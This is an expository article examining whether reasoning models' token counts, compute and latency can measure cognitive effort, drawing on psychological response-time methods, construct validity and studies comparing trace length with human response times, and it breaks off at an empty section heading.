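# Can token counts, compute and response latency be read as a language model's cognitive effort?

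## What do psychologists infer from response time, and what would a model measure have to do to match it?

Response time is how long a person takes to answer a problem after it is presented. Psychologists have used it since the 1860s to draw conclusions about mental processing, which they cannot observe directly. If people take longer on one kind of problem than on another, the extra time suggests extra processing. Researchers now give the same problems to language models and need a substitute for response time. They have mostly chosen the amount of text a model writes before it answers. Other candidates are the amount of computing the model uses and the seconds it takes.

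A person asked to add 47 and 38 adds 7 and 8, carries the one and says "85" after perhaps three seconds. A model given the same problem writes a few lines of working before it answers. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) compares people with OpenAI's GPT-OSS models on arithmetic problems, using response time for people and the length of the working for the models.

Many of these comparisons use the word "effort" for both people and models. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026), a study of how people and models handle invented words, defines model effort as the amount of reasoning text per trial and uses people's average response time as the index of their processing effort. The comparison therefore depends on two inferences, from a person's response time to their effort and from the amount of text a model produces to its effort. Psychologists have long debated the first inference, which is shakier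 than the newer studies tend to assume.

### What a response time contains

In a typical experiment, as *Modern mental chronometry* describes it, a person sees or hears a warning signal, waits briefly, and then gets the stimulus. The clock starts when the stimulus appears and stops when the person responds. It therefore runs through everything in between. Sigman and Dehaene (2005), in *Parsing a Cognitive Task*, modelled a number-comparison task as three stages in a row: perceiving the number, deciding, and making the response. In symbols,

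response time = perceiving + deciding + responding.

When a person solves 47 + 38, only the middle term measures the time spent adding. The rest is time spent reading the digits and moving the mouth or a finger to answer.

In 1865 the Dutch physiologist Franciscus Donders reported to the Royal Academy in Amsterdam a way to isolate the time taken by one mental operation. He timed people on a simple task, timed them again on a task that added one operation, and subtracted. In one experiment people signalled with the right hand for a red light and the left hand for a white one. According to an early medical review, *Physiology and Pathology of the Brain and Nervous System*, telling the colours apart and choosing a hand added 0.154 seconds to the time people needed just to react to a light. By the same logic, since 47 + 38 needs a carry and 41 + 38 does not, the difference between their response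 times should be the time it takes to carry.

The subtraction works only if the new stage slots in and leaves the other stages as they were. Alexander, Trengove and van Leeuwen (2015), in *Donders is dead*, call this the assumption of additivity, and they quote Donders's own doubts about it from 1868. If someone enters a room by two different doors to do something there, he wrote, it is unlikely that they will leave by a third door after the same interval. His data gave him reason to worry. Radboud University's *Biography F.C. Donders* quotes his observation that people were slower, and made more errors, when they had to move the hand on the opposite side from the one he had stimulated. The side to detect and the movement to make were the same as before, and only the pairing had changed. Arithmetic has a similar case. In *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* the carry produced a statistically significant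 slowdown when people saw the problems in digits, and none when they saw them in words. (A result short of significance does not show that the effect is zero, but it is not what a fixed "carrying time" would lead one to expect.)

There is a further problem, which would remain even if the stages did add up. People can choose how careful to be. The standard models of quick decisions treat deciding as the gradual accumulation of noisy evidence: the evidence for one answer or the other drifts up and down, and the person responds when the running total reaches a threshold. Let *v* be the average rate at which evidence arrives, which is high for easy problems, and let *a* be the threshold, which is high for cautious people. In the simplest version, with two possible answers, no initial bias and the noise set to 1,

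probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−2*av*))

average decision time = (*a*/*v*) × tanh(*av*).

Suppose *v* = 1 and *a* = 1. The person is right 88% of the time and takes 0.76 time units on average. If the experimenter asks for more care and the threshold *a* rises to 1.5, accuracy on the same problem rises to 95% and the average decision takes 1.36 units, nearly 80% longer. If instead the problem is twice as easy (*v* = 2) and the person is more cautious still (*a* = 1.53), the average time is 0.76 again, but accuracy is 99.8%. Someone who saw only the two identical times would conclude that the problems were equally hard, so psychologists record errors along with times. Multi-step sums do not fit a model built for quick two-way choices very well, but people doing them also trade speed against accuracy.

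### Time, difficulty and effort

Response time therefore reflects several factors, including how cautious a person is. Cognitive effort is distinct from both response time and caution. It is the controlled, taxing intensity with which a person applies mental resources to a task, and it doesn't always rise and fall with response time or the difficulty of the item.

Response time can mislead as a measure of either effort or difficulty. Copying a hundred names from one list to another takes several minutes but almost no effort, so a researcher who used response time to measure effort would greatly overestimate the effort involved. Multiplying 4,387 by 962 without paper is hard for almost anybody, but a person who meets it in a quiz with no prize may make little effort and write down a guess after three seconds. A researcher who used response time to measure difficulty would then underestimate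 how hard the problem is.

An older view in psychology treats effort as the intensity of attention, meaning how hard a person is concentrating at a given moment. On this view effort is more like a rate than a duration, so effort and response time don't determine each other. Pupil size can also indicate effort. During mental arithmetic, people's pupils widen until just before they answer and then return to their original size, and they widen more for harder equations. Pupils also respond to light and excitement, so pupil size isn't a clean measure either, but its flaws differ from those of response time.

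Later accounts treat mental effort as the outcome of a decision that weighs the benefit of thinking against the time and limited capacity for control it uses. Russek, Acosta‐Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, review many experiments in which people adjusted their effort to the rewards on offer and to how much the effort would help, and they note that some work disputes these accounts. The person who guesses at 4,387 × 962 fits these accounts well enough, since the answer was worth nothing to them.

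### Thinking time in twelve million chess games

The chess study shows how much work it takes to get from human response times to a claim about the mind. Russek and colleagues asked whether people spend time thinking when thinking is useful. They used 12.49 million games from 2019 on Lichess, a website that gives each player a clock, makes a player lose if it runs out, and records the time spent on every move.

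They then needed a measure of how much thinking would pay in each position, and it had to come from somewhere other than the players' times. They got it from Stockfish, a chess program. Stockfish evaluated each position after looking one step ahead and again after looking fifteen steps ahead, which is enough for it to play above grandmaster level. The benefit of computation is

Δ*U* = *U*(best move after the deep search) − *U*(best move after the shallow search),

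where *U* is the deep search's evaluation of a move, converted into a probability of winning. If both searches pick the same move, Δ*U* is zero and there was nothing to gain by thinking. If the shallow choice walks into a forced loss, Δ*U* is large.

Players took longer where Δ*U* was larger, in all eleven time limits studied. A rise in Δ*U* from 0 to 0.4 was associated with about 0.67 seconds more thinking in 60-second games and about 6.7 seconds more in 600-second games. The relationship was somewhat stronger in better players. It also held among positions where thinking turned out to change nothing but players could not have known that beforehand.

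Russek and colleagues also computed how fast real players' chances of winning fall as their clocks run down, and used this to work out the longest time that a given benefit would justify. This limit rises steeply with the benefit at first, then flattens, and it depends on the time remaining. The players' actual times flattened too. Russek and colleagues acknowledge that this flattening could also reflect Hick's law, the finding that in many tasks response time grows with the logarithm of the number of options. But Hick's law, unlike the falling chance of winning, does not explain why players spend longer on the same position when they have more time on the clock.

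Real players did not fully match the calculated policy. A player following it would speed up steadily as time ran out, but real players were slowest in the middle of their clocks. Russek and colleagues claim only that players behave as if they weigh costs and benefits. The data do not show what goes on in players' heads, or how hard they were concentrating during those extra 6.7 seconds. The study supports a conclusion about how people allocate their time, and even that required independent measures of benefit and cost, as well as a rival explanation.

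### When a measurement measures what it is said to measure

Psychologists use the term construct validity for the degree to which a measurement reflects the thing it is said to measure. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, introduced the idea with an imaginary test, X, whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. That correlation is enough to justify using X to predict sweating, but it doesn't show that X measures proneness to anxiety, because X might measure academic ambition instead. X also correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career aims, which should be related to ambition. These results support the anxiety interpretation because the theory of anxiety predicts both the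 substantial correlations and the near-zero ones.

Several studies have found a correlation between language models' token counts and human response times. That token counts measure effort is an interpretation, which the correlation alone can't establish.

Cronbach and Meehl give another example that is even closer to response time. A researcher might define hunger as the time since an animal last ate, which is easy to measure and roughly tracks hunger. But anyone who thinks of hunger as a bodily need will reject this definition, because it ignores how much energy the animal has used since then. Elapsed time is a similarly rough measure of effort. They also point out that the standard used to check a test is sometimes no better than the test itself. If response time is an imperfect measure of human effort, a model measure that agrees with it perfectly has the same imperfections.

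Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, set out a procedure for gathering two kinds of further evidence. Convergent evidence is agreement between different methods of measuring the same thing. Discriminant evidence is a lack of agreement with measures of different things, so a test can fail by correlating too strongly with them. In one of their examples, a 1937 study of animal drives, hunger measured by an activity wheel correlated 0.48 with hunger measured by an obstruction box, but 0.87 with thirst measured by the activity wheel. The wheel scores mostly reflected something about the wheel rather than the drive being measured.

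A model measure might agree with human response time only because both depend on question length. In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), people took longer to answer longer questions (a correlation of 0.669), so the analysis removed the influence of question length from both measures before comparing them.

*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) sets a stricter condition. It counts a test as valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and changes in it cause changes in the test result. Correlation doesn't settle whether a test is valid. Children's height predicts their vocabulary because both increase with age, but measuring height doesn't measure vocabulary. Cronbach and Meehl's approach lets a researcher start with a vague idea of effort in a model and sharpen it as evidence comes in. Under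 Borsboom and colleagues' condition, a token count measures effort only if effort exists in the model and changes in it cause changes in the count.

Statistical methods that psychologists use to measure people's abilities can measure something else in language models. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) examines attempts to use these methods to extract models' general abilities from their test scores. The extracted "abilities" were often little more than proxies for model size.

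### What a model produces that can stand in for time

A language model predicts how a text continues. It reads and writes text in tokens, which are often words or parts of words. Each run of the network, called a forward pass, ordinarily produces one new token. To write "85" after "47 + 38 =", the model runs a forward pass, adds the resulting token to the text, and repeats this with the longer text until it produces a token that marks the end.

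A reasoning model is a language model trained, usually by reinforcement learning on checkable answers, to write out intermediate text before it answers. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour led to a reward, here a right answer. The intermediate text is called the reasoning trace, and the token count is the number of tokens in it. Many reasoning models also have an effort setting, such as low, medium or high, that lets users ask for more or less reasoning.

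Before reasoning models, researchers compared models with human timing indirectly, by using surprisal, a measure of how unexpected a word is to the model, to predict how long people would take to read it. A reasoning trace looks like a more direct comparison, as *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) argues, because its length can vary from one problem to the next. The network does roughly the same amount of arithmetic for each token whether the problem is hard or easy, so a model ordinarily does more work on a hard problem by writing more tokens.

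Three measures could take the place of response time. Token count is the length of the trace. Compute is how much calculation the hardware performs. Latency is how long the model service takes to respond, and only latency is measured in the same units as response time. For 47 + 38, a researcher might record 60 tokens, billions of arithmetic operations and 0.8 seconds, but couldn't calculate any of these numbers from another without knowing more about the model and the machine.

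The token count of a model's trace leaves out most of what corresponds to perceiving and responding, which a person's response time includes. The model reads the question before it writes the trace and writes the answer after it. But a user who moves the effort setting from low to high can lengthen the trace for the same sum, much as an experimenter who asks for care can lengthen a person's response time. So a token count, like a response time, needs an error rate beside it, and it means little unless the effort setting stayed the same.

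### Four readings of a token count

People who report token counts draw at least four different conclusions from them, and each needs its own evidence. For example, a model might write 60 tokens for 47 + 38 and 600 for a harder sum.

*Spending* is the non-psychological reading that the model used more computation on the harder sum. It requires that the count include every token the model produced and that the researcher know how much computation a token takes.

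On the *demand* reading, a longer trace means that the problem was harder for the model. To test this, a researcher needs a measure of difficulty that does not come from the trace, and the obvious one is how often the model gets the item wrong at a fixed effort setting. Token counts should rise with that error rate (convergent evidence) but not when someone pads the question with irrelevant words (discriminant evidence). Human response times are only indirect support, since a problem can be slow for people and trivial for a model. Even a strong match with people would not show that the two solve the problem in the same way. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* notes that correlations do not establish a connection at the level of the algorithm.

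*Allocation* is the reading that the model decided to devote more computation to the harder sum. A test of it should follow the chess study. For each problem, a researcher would measure how much the model's accuracy improves when it writes more, then check whether it does write more where the improvement is larger. Difficulty is no substitute for this measure, because a problem can be so hard that the model fails it at any length, and extra tokens then don't help. The trace should also shorten when tokens become expensive. If the user chose the high setting, part of the allocation was the user's, and part may have happened months earlier in training. Russek and colleagues showed only that players act as if they weigh the benefits of thinking longer against the drawbacks, and a model could meet that standard without making anything that deserves to be called a decision during the run.

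The *effort* reading is that the model exerted itself in something like the way a person does. This requires the evidence for allocation and much more, because effort in people burdens the person making it. The company that runs the model pays the electricity bill, so that doesn't count. A researcher would have to find a burden on the model itself, show that the model avoids it when the reward is low, and separate the intensity of the model's processing from the length of its output, as pupil measurements help to do for people. By Borsboom's condition, the model would also need a state whose changes make the trace longer or shorter.

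How much these last demands differ from the others depends partly on how a researcher defines effort. Cronbach and Meehl observed that if one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" for open assault and another includes repressed hostility, evidence that convinces the second will not convince the first. Similarly, one researcher may use "effort" to mean the amount of processing, and another may use it to mean a burden that somebody bears. The difference between the 60 tokens and the 600 may already convince the first researcher, but the second would need much more evidence.

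## Do reasoning models write more on the problems that take people longer?

Five research teams have compared people's response times with reasoning models' token counts on the same problems. Four found that the models tended to write more on problems that took people longer, and one found almost no relationship. The size of the effect depends heavily on whether researchers compare single answers, single problems or whole categories of problem, and it is largest for categories.

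### The seven-task study

Three of the other four teams build on a comparison from MIT, *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (De Varda, D'Elia, Kean and colleagues, 2025). The preprint covered four kinds of reasoning, and the article that followed in November 2025 covered seven: arithmetic in digits, arithmetic in words, syllogisms, formal logic, relational problems (A is taller than B, B is taller than C), intuitive judgements about causes, and puzzles from the ARC challenge. An ARC puzzle shows pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new one. The main model was DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, and the team repeated the analysis with five other open models.

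The researchers timed people to the millisecond but did not time the models. According to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, de Varda thought that a model's processing time depends more on the hardware than on the effort the model puts into a problem, so he counted tokens instead. That is a sensible reason not to time the models, but counting tokens instead assumes from the start that they measure effort.

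The analysis uses the logarithms of both quantities because a few very slow answers and very long traces would otherwise dominate it. On a logarithmic scale, going from 3 to 6 seconds counts as much as going from 30 to 60. The correlation between the two logarithms is 1 if the points lie exactly on a rising line and 0 if there is no linear relation. The squared correlation is the share of the variation in one logarithm that the other accounts for.

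*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, by Yueqing Hu and Tianhong Wang, quotes two correlations between DeepSeek-R1's token counts and people's average times. Within a task, for example among the syllogisms, the correlation was 0.57 on average, so in a typical task the token counts accounted for about a third of the variation in how long problems took people. Other researchers report that this correlation ranged from 0.34 to 0.89 depending on the task. Across tasks, with one average per task, the correlation was 0.97.

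Hu and Wang then ran six of the seven tasks, all but ARC, with OpenAI's two GPT-OSS models and found positive correlations in every task, from 0.24 to 0.91. Some of these correlations rest on little data. The relational task had 84 problems and 310 participants, but the syllogism task had only 24 participants and the formal logic task only 20 problems. With 20 problems, a true correlation of 0.5 can easily come out as 0.1 or nearly 0.8.

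The journal that published the MIT article later published three critical letters. According to Hu and Wang's summary, the letters concern what the correlation means. Vankov and colleagues suspect that it reflects learned habits about how much to write, Hu doubts that the text faithfully represents the computation behind it, and Dujmović objects to inferring shared mechanisms from similar behaviour.

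### Why 0.97 across seven tasks is weaker evidence than it looks

The correlation of 0.97 is computed from seven points, one for each task. If the lengths of DeepSeek-R1's traces were randomly shuffled among the problems within each task, the correlations within tasks would fall to about zero, but the seven averages would stay the same, and so would the correlation across tasks. The 0.97 therefore gives no information about whether the model writes more on the particular syllogisms that people find hard.

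It does show that people and the model put the tasks in nearly the same order, with arithmetic at the low end and ARC at the high end. But sums and grid puzzles differ in almost every way, including how much there is to read, how many steps the solution takes and how long the answer is. Any quantity that is small for sums and large for grid puzzles, which might include the number of characters in the question, will probably correlate strongly with human time over these seven points. Seven points are too few to tell such explanations apart.

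Seven tasks also give only an imprecise estimate of the correlation. If they were a random sample of reasoning tasks (they are not), the 95% confidence interval around 0.97 would run from about 0.80 to nearly 1. Hu and Wang report a correlation of 0.89 across six tasks, and the same method gives an interval from about 0.28 to 0.99. Two of those six tasks are arithmetic in different notation, so there are fewer than six independent observations.

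A further reason for caution is that averaging raises correlations even inside a single task, as the sociologist Thomas Davidson demonstrates in *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty*. He showed 1,854 American adults 15 pairs of invented social media posts each and asked which post in the pair was more likely to violate a hate speech policy. The posts ranged over seven levels of offensiveness, from no slur to racist slurs, and Davidson also varied the topic, the author's race and gender, the replies and the number of likes. Six reasoning models judged the same pairs, among them OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4. Davidson then correlated token counts with human times at four levels of averaging:

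| What each point represents | Number of points | Correlation (range over six models) | Highest correlation to expect, given the noise in human times |
|---|---|---|---|
| One decision by one person | 27,071 | 0.15–0.19 | about 0.26 |
| Pairs with the same slurs, topics and user identities | 4,284 | 0.35–0.41 | 0.43 |
| Pairs with the same slurs and topics | 420 | 0.74–0.80 | 0.88 |
| Pairs with the same slurs | 28 | 0.85–0.93 | 0.99 |

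Every row uses the same data. For a single decision, a model's token count accounts for between 2% and 4% of the variation in how long the person took. Much of the rest comes from the person, who may read slowly or look away from the screen. Averaging over many people who saw the same combination of slurs cancels most of these delays and leaves the effect of the slurs. The 0.26 in the top row is rougher than the other ceilings because Davidson got it from a regression that includes the separate effects of everything he varied but not their combinations.

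Davidson checked whether averaging alone would produce the same rise by sorting the pairs at random into groups of the same sizes. The correlations stayed at 0.14 to 0.19, so averaging raises them only if the pairs in a group share something that affects both people and models. The correlations of 0.85 to 0.93 are real, but they are across 28 kinds of decision. A moderation team could use trace length to predict which kinds of comparison people will find hard, but it would learn very little about how long a moderator will take on a particular pair.

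This experiment has an advantage over the seven tasks because Davidson set the difficulty himself. Choosing between a racist post and a harmless one is easy because only one contains a slur. If both posts contain the same slur, the judge has to look at other things. People took 31% longer on same-slur pairs, and the models wrote between 51% and 306% more tokens. Since he assigned the slurs at random, the shared slur must have caused both increases. Without the same-slur pairs, the correlation is still 0.72 to 0.88 over the remaining 21 combinations.

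### The length of the question

Question length could account for some of these correlations, since people need longer to read a long question and models may restate its details.

In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, Henry Arthur of the University of Trento measured how serious this problem is. Abductive reasoning means choosing the best explanation for incomplete evidence. In one of his 160 items, Alec works at a Renaissance fair, and later "they" have to make something seem like part of the act. The correct explanation is that his phone rang during a performance, and the alternative is that he jumped up in front of everyone. Each of 120 people answered 40 items, so about 30 people answered each one. Arthur chose abductive reasoning because the form of a question doesn't reveal how difficult it is. With syllogisms, a model might have learned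 that certain patterns of "all" and "some" are hard and write more whenever it meets them.

The items ran from 19 to 70 words, and the correlation of 0.669 between their length and response time amounts to 45% of the variation between items. To remove this influence Arthur used partial correlations. He predicted each item's response time from its length and kept the part that the prediction missed, did the same for the token counts, and correlated what was left. If *x* is the token count, *y* the response time and *z* the length of the question, the result is

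partial correlation = (*r*<sub>xy</sub> − *r*<sub>xz</sub> *r*<sub>yz</sub>) / √((1 − *r*<sub>xz</sub>²)(1 − *r*<sub>yz</sub>²)).

Suppose a model's token counts correlate 0.5 with question length, and human times correlate 0.669 with it, as in Arthur. If length were the only link between token counts and human times, the two would correlate about 0.33 (0.5 × 0.669), and the partial correlation controlling for length would be zero. The 0.33 would then reflect only question length and would not be evidence of shared thinking.

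Arthur's partial correlations for the seven reasoning models ranged from 0.229 for Qwen3-32B to 0.552 for GPT-OSS-120B, with GPT-OSS-20B at 0.41 and DeepSeek-R1 at 0.327. Question length is therefore not the whole explanation, at least in this task. A longer story may be harder to explain as well as slower to read, and correcting for length removes that difficulty along with the reading time. The correction also leaves in the extra time people spend reading awkward sentences, which take longer than their word count predicts. Davidson largely avoided these problems because his posts share a format and the models' input hardly varies in size.

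Arthur also tested DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, with an added instruction to think step by step. Its partial correlation was 0.197, lower than that of any reasoning model. He concludes that reasoning traces capture something about the effort of thinking that ordinary text generation does not. The evidence for this is weak, since Qwen3-32B's correlation was only 0.03 higher and the gap between DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 was not statistically reliable (*p* = 0.217). Arthur's test treats the two correlations as if they came from separate samples, though both use the same human times, and a paired test might have detected a difference. On these data, the output length of a model told to think step by step may track human times almost as well as that of a model trained to reason.

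### One trace is a noisy measurement

Those figures come from a single trace per item. At each step a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Under greedy decoding, which Arthur used at first, it always takes the most probable one. Under sampling it draws a token at random according to the probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks less likely ones. Sampled traces for the same item vary in length, much as people vary in how long they take. Psychologists average over people, and Arthur tried averaging over traces.

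He ran GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-32B 25 times on each item and DeepSeek-R1 ten times, at the temperatures their developers recommend. The partial correlation rose from 0.41 to 0.55 for GPT-OSS-20B and from 0.23 to 0.32 for Qwen3-32B. For DeepSeek-R1 it rose from about 0.33 to 0.37, a difference that could be due to chance. The estimates for GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-32B took 18 or 19 runs to stabilize.

Psychologists have a standard formula for what noise does to a correlation:

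observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of measure 1 × reliability of measure 2),

where reliability is the share of a measure's variation that would recur if one measured again. If averaging over 25 runs removes nearly all the noise in GPT-OSS-20B's token counts, and noise is the only difference between the two results, then the reliability of a single trace's length is (0.41/0.55)², or about 0.56. Nearly half of the variation between items in one set of traces would be accident.

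That calculation may overstate the effect of averaging, because Arthur switched from greedy decoding to sampling at the same time as he went from one run to many. The way a model samples clearly matters. At a temperature of 2, far above the recommended range, the correlation for GPT-OSS-20B fell to 0.22 and had not stabilized after 25 runs. Greedy decoding also made the model repeat itself at length in some traces. But Arthur found that removing the most extreme traces made little difference, and he attributes the gain to less noise per item.

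Published correlations from single runs are therefore probably too low, as are correlations with hastily collected human times. However, a more reliable token count is not necessarily a better measure of effort.

Human times were quite reliable in Arthur's study (0.861, estimated by comparing random halves of the participants). After the correction for question length, the length of GPT-OSS-120B's traces accounted for 30% of the variation in human times between items, or 35% of the variation that isn't noise, by his estimate. Even for the model that matched people best, trace length left most of the stable differences in how long people take unexplained.

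### Invented words

The correspondence nearly disappears in *Pseudowords as probes*, a study of invented words by Jing Chen and colleagues. It reuses two Italian experiments, each with 60 participants and 50 items. In one, people saw a real word, such as *alcolismo* (alcoholism), and chose which of two invented words, such as *enfi* and *mavinchi*, seemed closer in meaning. In the other, they saw an invented word and chose between two real ones. Chen and colleagues gave the same items to DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini, three times each, with a plain prompt and with one that told the model to answer as a native Italian speaker.

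Of the eight correlations between token counts and human times, one was statistically reliable, at 0.28 (*p* = 0.046), for o4-mini with the plain prompt in the experiment with two invented options. None of the other seven exceeded 0.23. If token counts and human times were unrelated, at least one of eight independent tests at the 5% threshold would still come out significant about a third of the time. Chen and colleagues conclude that their results do not support a general correspondence, and they ask readers to treat correlations based on 50 items with caution.

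The caution is fair, since 50 items are too few to distinguish a correlation of 0.2 from zero, but they are enough to rule out some larger values. Even for the highest correlation, 0.28, the 95% confidence interval ends at about 0.52, below the average of 0.57 that de Varda's team found across the seven tasks. So these data are compatible with a weak relation between trace length and human time, but not with one as strong as that average.

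There are several possible reasons. Most items split people's opinions almost evenly, so few were easy, and a correlation shrinks when all the items are about equally hard. The models' answers also varied between runs. DeepSeek-R1 gave the same answer in all three runs on at most 52% of items, and if its token counts varied as much, three runs may be too few for a reliable average.

Another possibility is that people and models find different items hard. Chen and colleagues note that models receive an invented word in fragments that depend on how often letter sequences occur in text. The tokenizer of OpenAI's GPT-4o (the component that cuts text into tokens) splits *mesetta* into *mes* and *etta*, which isolates a real Italian ending, but breaks *silargloipe* into four uninformative pieces. An Italian reader can use all the overlapping fragments of familiar words in both. DeepSeek-R1 made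 the same choice as individual participants on between 48.5% and 58.3% of trials, where guessing would give 50%. If the model isn't responding to the cues that make an item easy or hard for people, there is no reason to expect its trace length to follow their response times.

On the abductive items, by contrast, people answered 82.5% correctly when DeepSeek-R1 was right and only 47.8% when it was wrong, which suggests that the same items were hard for both. Token counts also followed human times on this task. Two tasks are too few to establish a general pattern, but they fit the idea that token counts reflect what is hard for the model, and match human times to the extent that people find the same things hard.

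### Tokens are not seconds

Correlation doesn't depend on units, so if a model wrote ten times as many tokens on every problem, its correlation with human times would stay the same. A high correlation therefore doesn't give a rate for converting tokens to seconds, and the evidence suggests that no single rate exists.

The usual way to look for an exchange rate is to fit a power law,

human time = *c* × (token count)<sup>*β*</sup>,

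where *c* is a constant. If *β* were 1, each token would correspond to a fixed number of seconds. Davidson estimated *β* for each of his six models from single decisions and got values between 0.09 and 0.28. With those values, a trace twice as long goes with a human time only 6% to 21% longer.

Noise in the token counts lowers such estimates, so the true values could be higher. Davidson's same-slur pairs provide a rough check, because the experimenter caused the difference in difficulty and the averages cover thousands of decisions. Dividing the logarithm of the human increase (31%) by the logarithm of the model's increase gives a *β* of about 0.66 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote 51% more, and about 0.20 for Qwen 3.5 9B, a small open model from Alibaba that wrote 306% more. Both calculations used the same people and posts, so *β* depends on the model.

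The answer also depends on the problems. Grok 4 wrote more than ten times as many tokens to compare a homophobic post with a racist one as to compare a racist post with one that had no slur, while people took 26% longer. The distribution of human times, adjusted for the person and for practice, has a single hump. The token counts of five of the six models depart from that shape, and several seem to have two humps, one of short traces for obvious pairs and one of long traces for close calls.

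Raw token counts can't be safely compared between models either. For the same pairs, on which people spent 15.3 seconds on average, o3 averaged 304 tokens and Qwen 3.5 9B averaged 2,101. This doesn't mean the pairs were seven times as hard for Qwen, since models differ in how they split text into tokens and in how much they write in general. OpenAI also reports o3's tokens only in blocks of 64. The evidence supports comparing only which problems get longer traces from one model at one setting. It doesn't support statements such as "this problem took the model the equivalent of forty seconds of human thought."

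### Which reading the correlation supports

A positive correlation across problems mainly supports reading token counts as a measure of how demanding a problem is. The support is indirect because human time measures difficulty for people. It is strongest in Davidson's experiment, where people slowed down and models wrote more when he made the choices harder, and in Arthur's, where people and models also failed on similar items.

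Human times have no bearing on whether token counts measure spending, and they are the wrong comparison for testing allocation. A test like the chess study's would need to correlate token counts with how much accuracy the model would gain by writing more on each problem, and none of the five studies of models does this. A model that had only learned to write more whenever two options look similar would produce the same correlation in Davidson's experiment, and he acknowledges that his models may have learned a general tendency of this kind. The pattern across problems also need not hold within a single problem. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) reports that, on the same problem, models write more when they get it wrong, while people spend less time when they do.

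Even a perfect correlation between token counts and people's response times would not support reading token counts as cognitive effort, because token counts would then have every flaw that response time has as a measure of effort.

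## Does every token stand for the same amount of computing?

A standard language model does almost the same number of calculations for every token it writes, whether the token completes a proof or is the word "the". Researchers who compare token counts with response times treat a trace of 600 tokens as ten times as much processing as a trace of 60. If processing means the number of calculations, this is nearly right, at least for short traces from one model.

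People can also vary how hard they concentrate, but a model can't vary the intensity of an ordinary forward pass. It can only do more arithmetic on a problem by running more passes.

### The arithmetic behind one token

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that pass each token through a fixed stack of layers. The model represents each token as a list of numbers, and the length of the list is the model's width. Each layer multiplies the list by tables of stored numbers, called parameters or weights, and uses an operation called attention to bring in information from the earlier text.

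Multiplying by the weights takes two operations per weight, one multiplication and one addition (*CWM*, 2025). This work does not depend on how much text came before (*xLSTM Scaling Laws*, 2025). Attention does depend on it, because the model has to compare the new token with every earlier one. The model avoids processing the old text again by caching some results for each earlier token (*All About Transformer Inference*), but it still has to make these comparisons.

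Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, puts the two parts together:

operations for one token ≈ 2*N* + 4 × *L* × *d* × *n*,

where *N* is the number of parameters, *L* the number of layers, *d* the width and *n* the number of earlier tokens. A formula for the cost of training provides a check. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) uses 6*N* + 12*Ldn* operations per token. Training consists of a forward pass and a backward pass that costs about twice as much, so the forward pass should be a third of the total, and a third of the total is Erdil's formula.

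A dense model uses all its weights for every token. If it has 70 billion parameters, 80 layers and a width of 8,192, applying the weights takes 140 billion operations per token. Attention takes 4 × 80 × 8,192, or about 2.6 million, operations for each earlier token.

| Earlier tokens | Weights (billions of operations) | Attention (billions of operations) | Cost relative to the first token |
|---|---|---|---|
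| 1,000 | 140 | 2.6 | 1.02 |
| 10,000 | 140 | 26 | 1.19 |
| 53,400 | 140 | 140 | 2.00 |
| 100,000 | 140 | 262 | 2.87 |

The formula does not depend on the text's content, so a filler token takes as much computation as a token in the decisive step of an argument at the same position.

For a whole trace, *LEAP-LLM* (2026) adds up the attention operations for successive tokens, which gives a term that grows with the square of the trace's length. If the question is short, the 70-billion-parameter model takes about 1.41 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations to produce 1,000 tokens and about 2.71 × 10<sup>16</sup> to produce 100,000, so a hundred times as many tokens require about 192 times as much arithmetic. In the longer trace, the last token takes nearly three times as many operations as the first, whatever the token is. Reporting compute instead of tokens would therefore nearly double the ratio between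 the two traces, and none of that increase would reflect the difficulty of the later steps.

This hardly affects the comparisons with people so far. For traces of a few hundred to a few thousand tokens, attention adds at most a few percent to the computation in a model like this one. Some researchers leave it out of their estimates. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) does so because attention accounted for about 2% of operations in pretraining. At 53,000 tokens, leaving it out would miss half the computation for each new token.

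The crossing point also depends on the design. DeepSeek-V3, the base model for DeepSeek-R1, uses a form of attention that shrinks the cache but, by Erdil's calculation, quadruples the arithmetic of attention. In the 70-billion-parameter example, that change would lower the crossing point to about 13,000 tokens. Published formulas differ for another common design, in which several comparisons share cached results. *Efficiency-Effectiveness Reranking FLOPs for LLM-based Rerankers* (Peng, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reduces the arithmetic in proportion to the sharing, while Erdil reduces only the cache size. Erdil is probably right, because the model still has to make every comparison.

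Even when a model uses the same amount of compute for every token, its token count is a poor measure of compute unless its size is known. For this reason, Peng and colleagues criticize researchers who use token counts or forward passes to measure computing. One token from the 70-billion-parameter model takes about 23 times as much arithmetic as one from a dense model with 3 billion parameters. In Davidson's experiment, Qwen 3.5 9B wrote about seven times as many tokens as o3, but OpenAI has not published o3's size, so outsiders can't tell which model did more computing.

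The token count of a trace also leaves out the computation needed to read the question. If an ARC puzzle is 2,000 tokens long and the trace is 500, the model does about four times as much arithmetic reading the puzzle as reasoning about it.

### Architectures that vary the work

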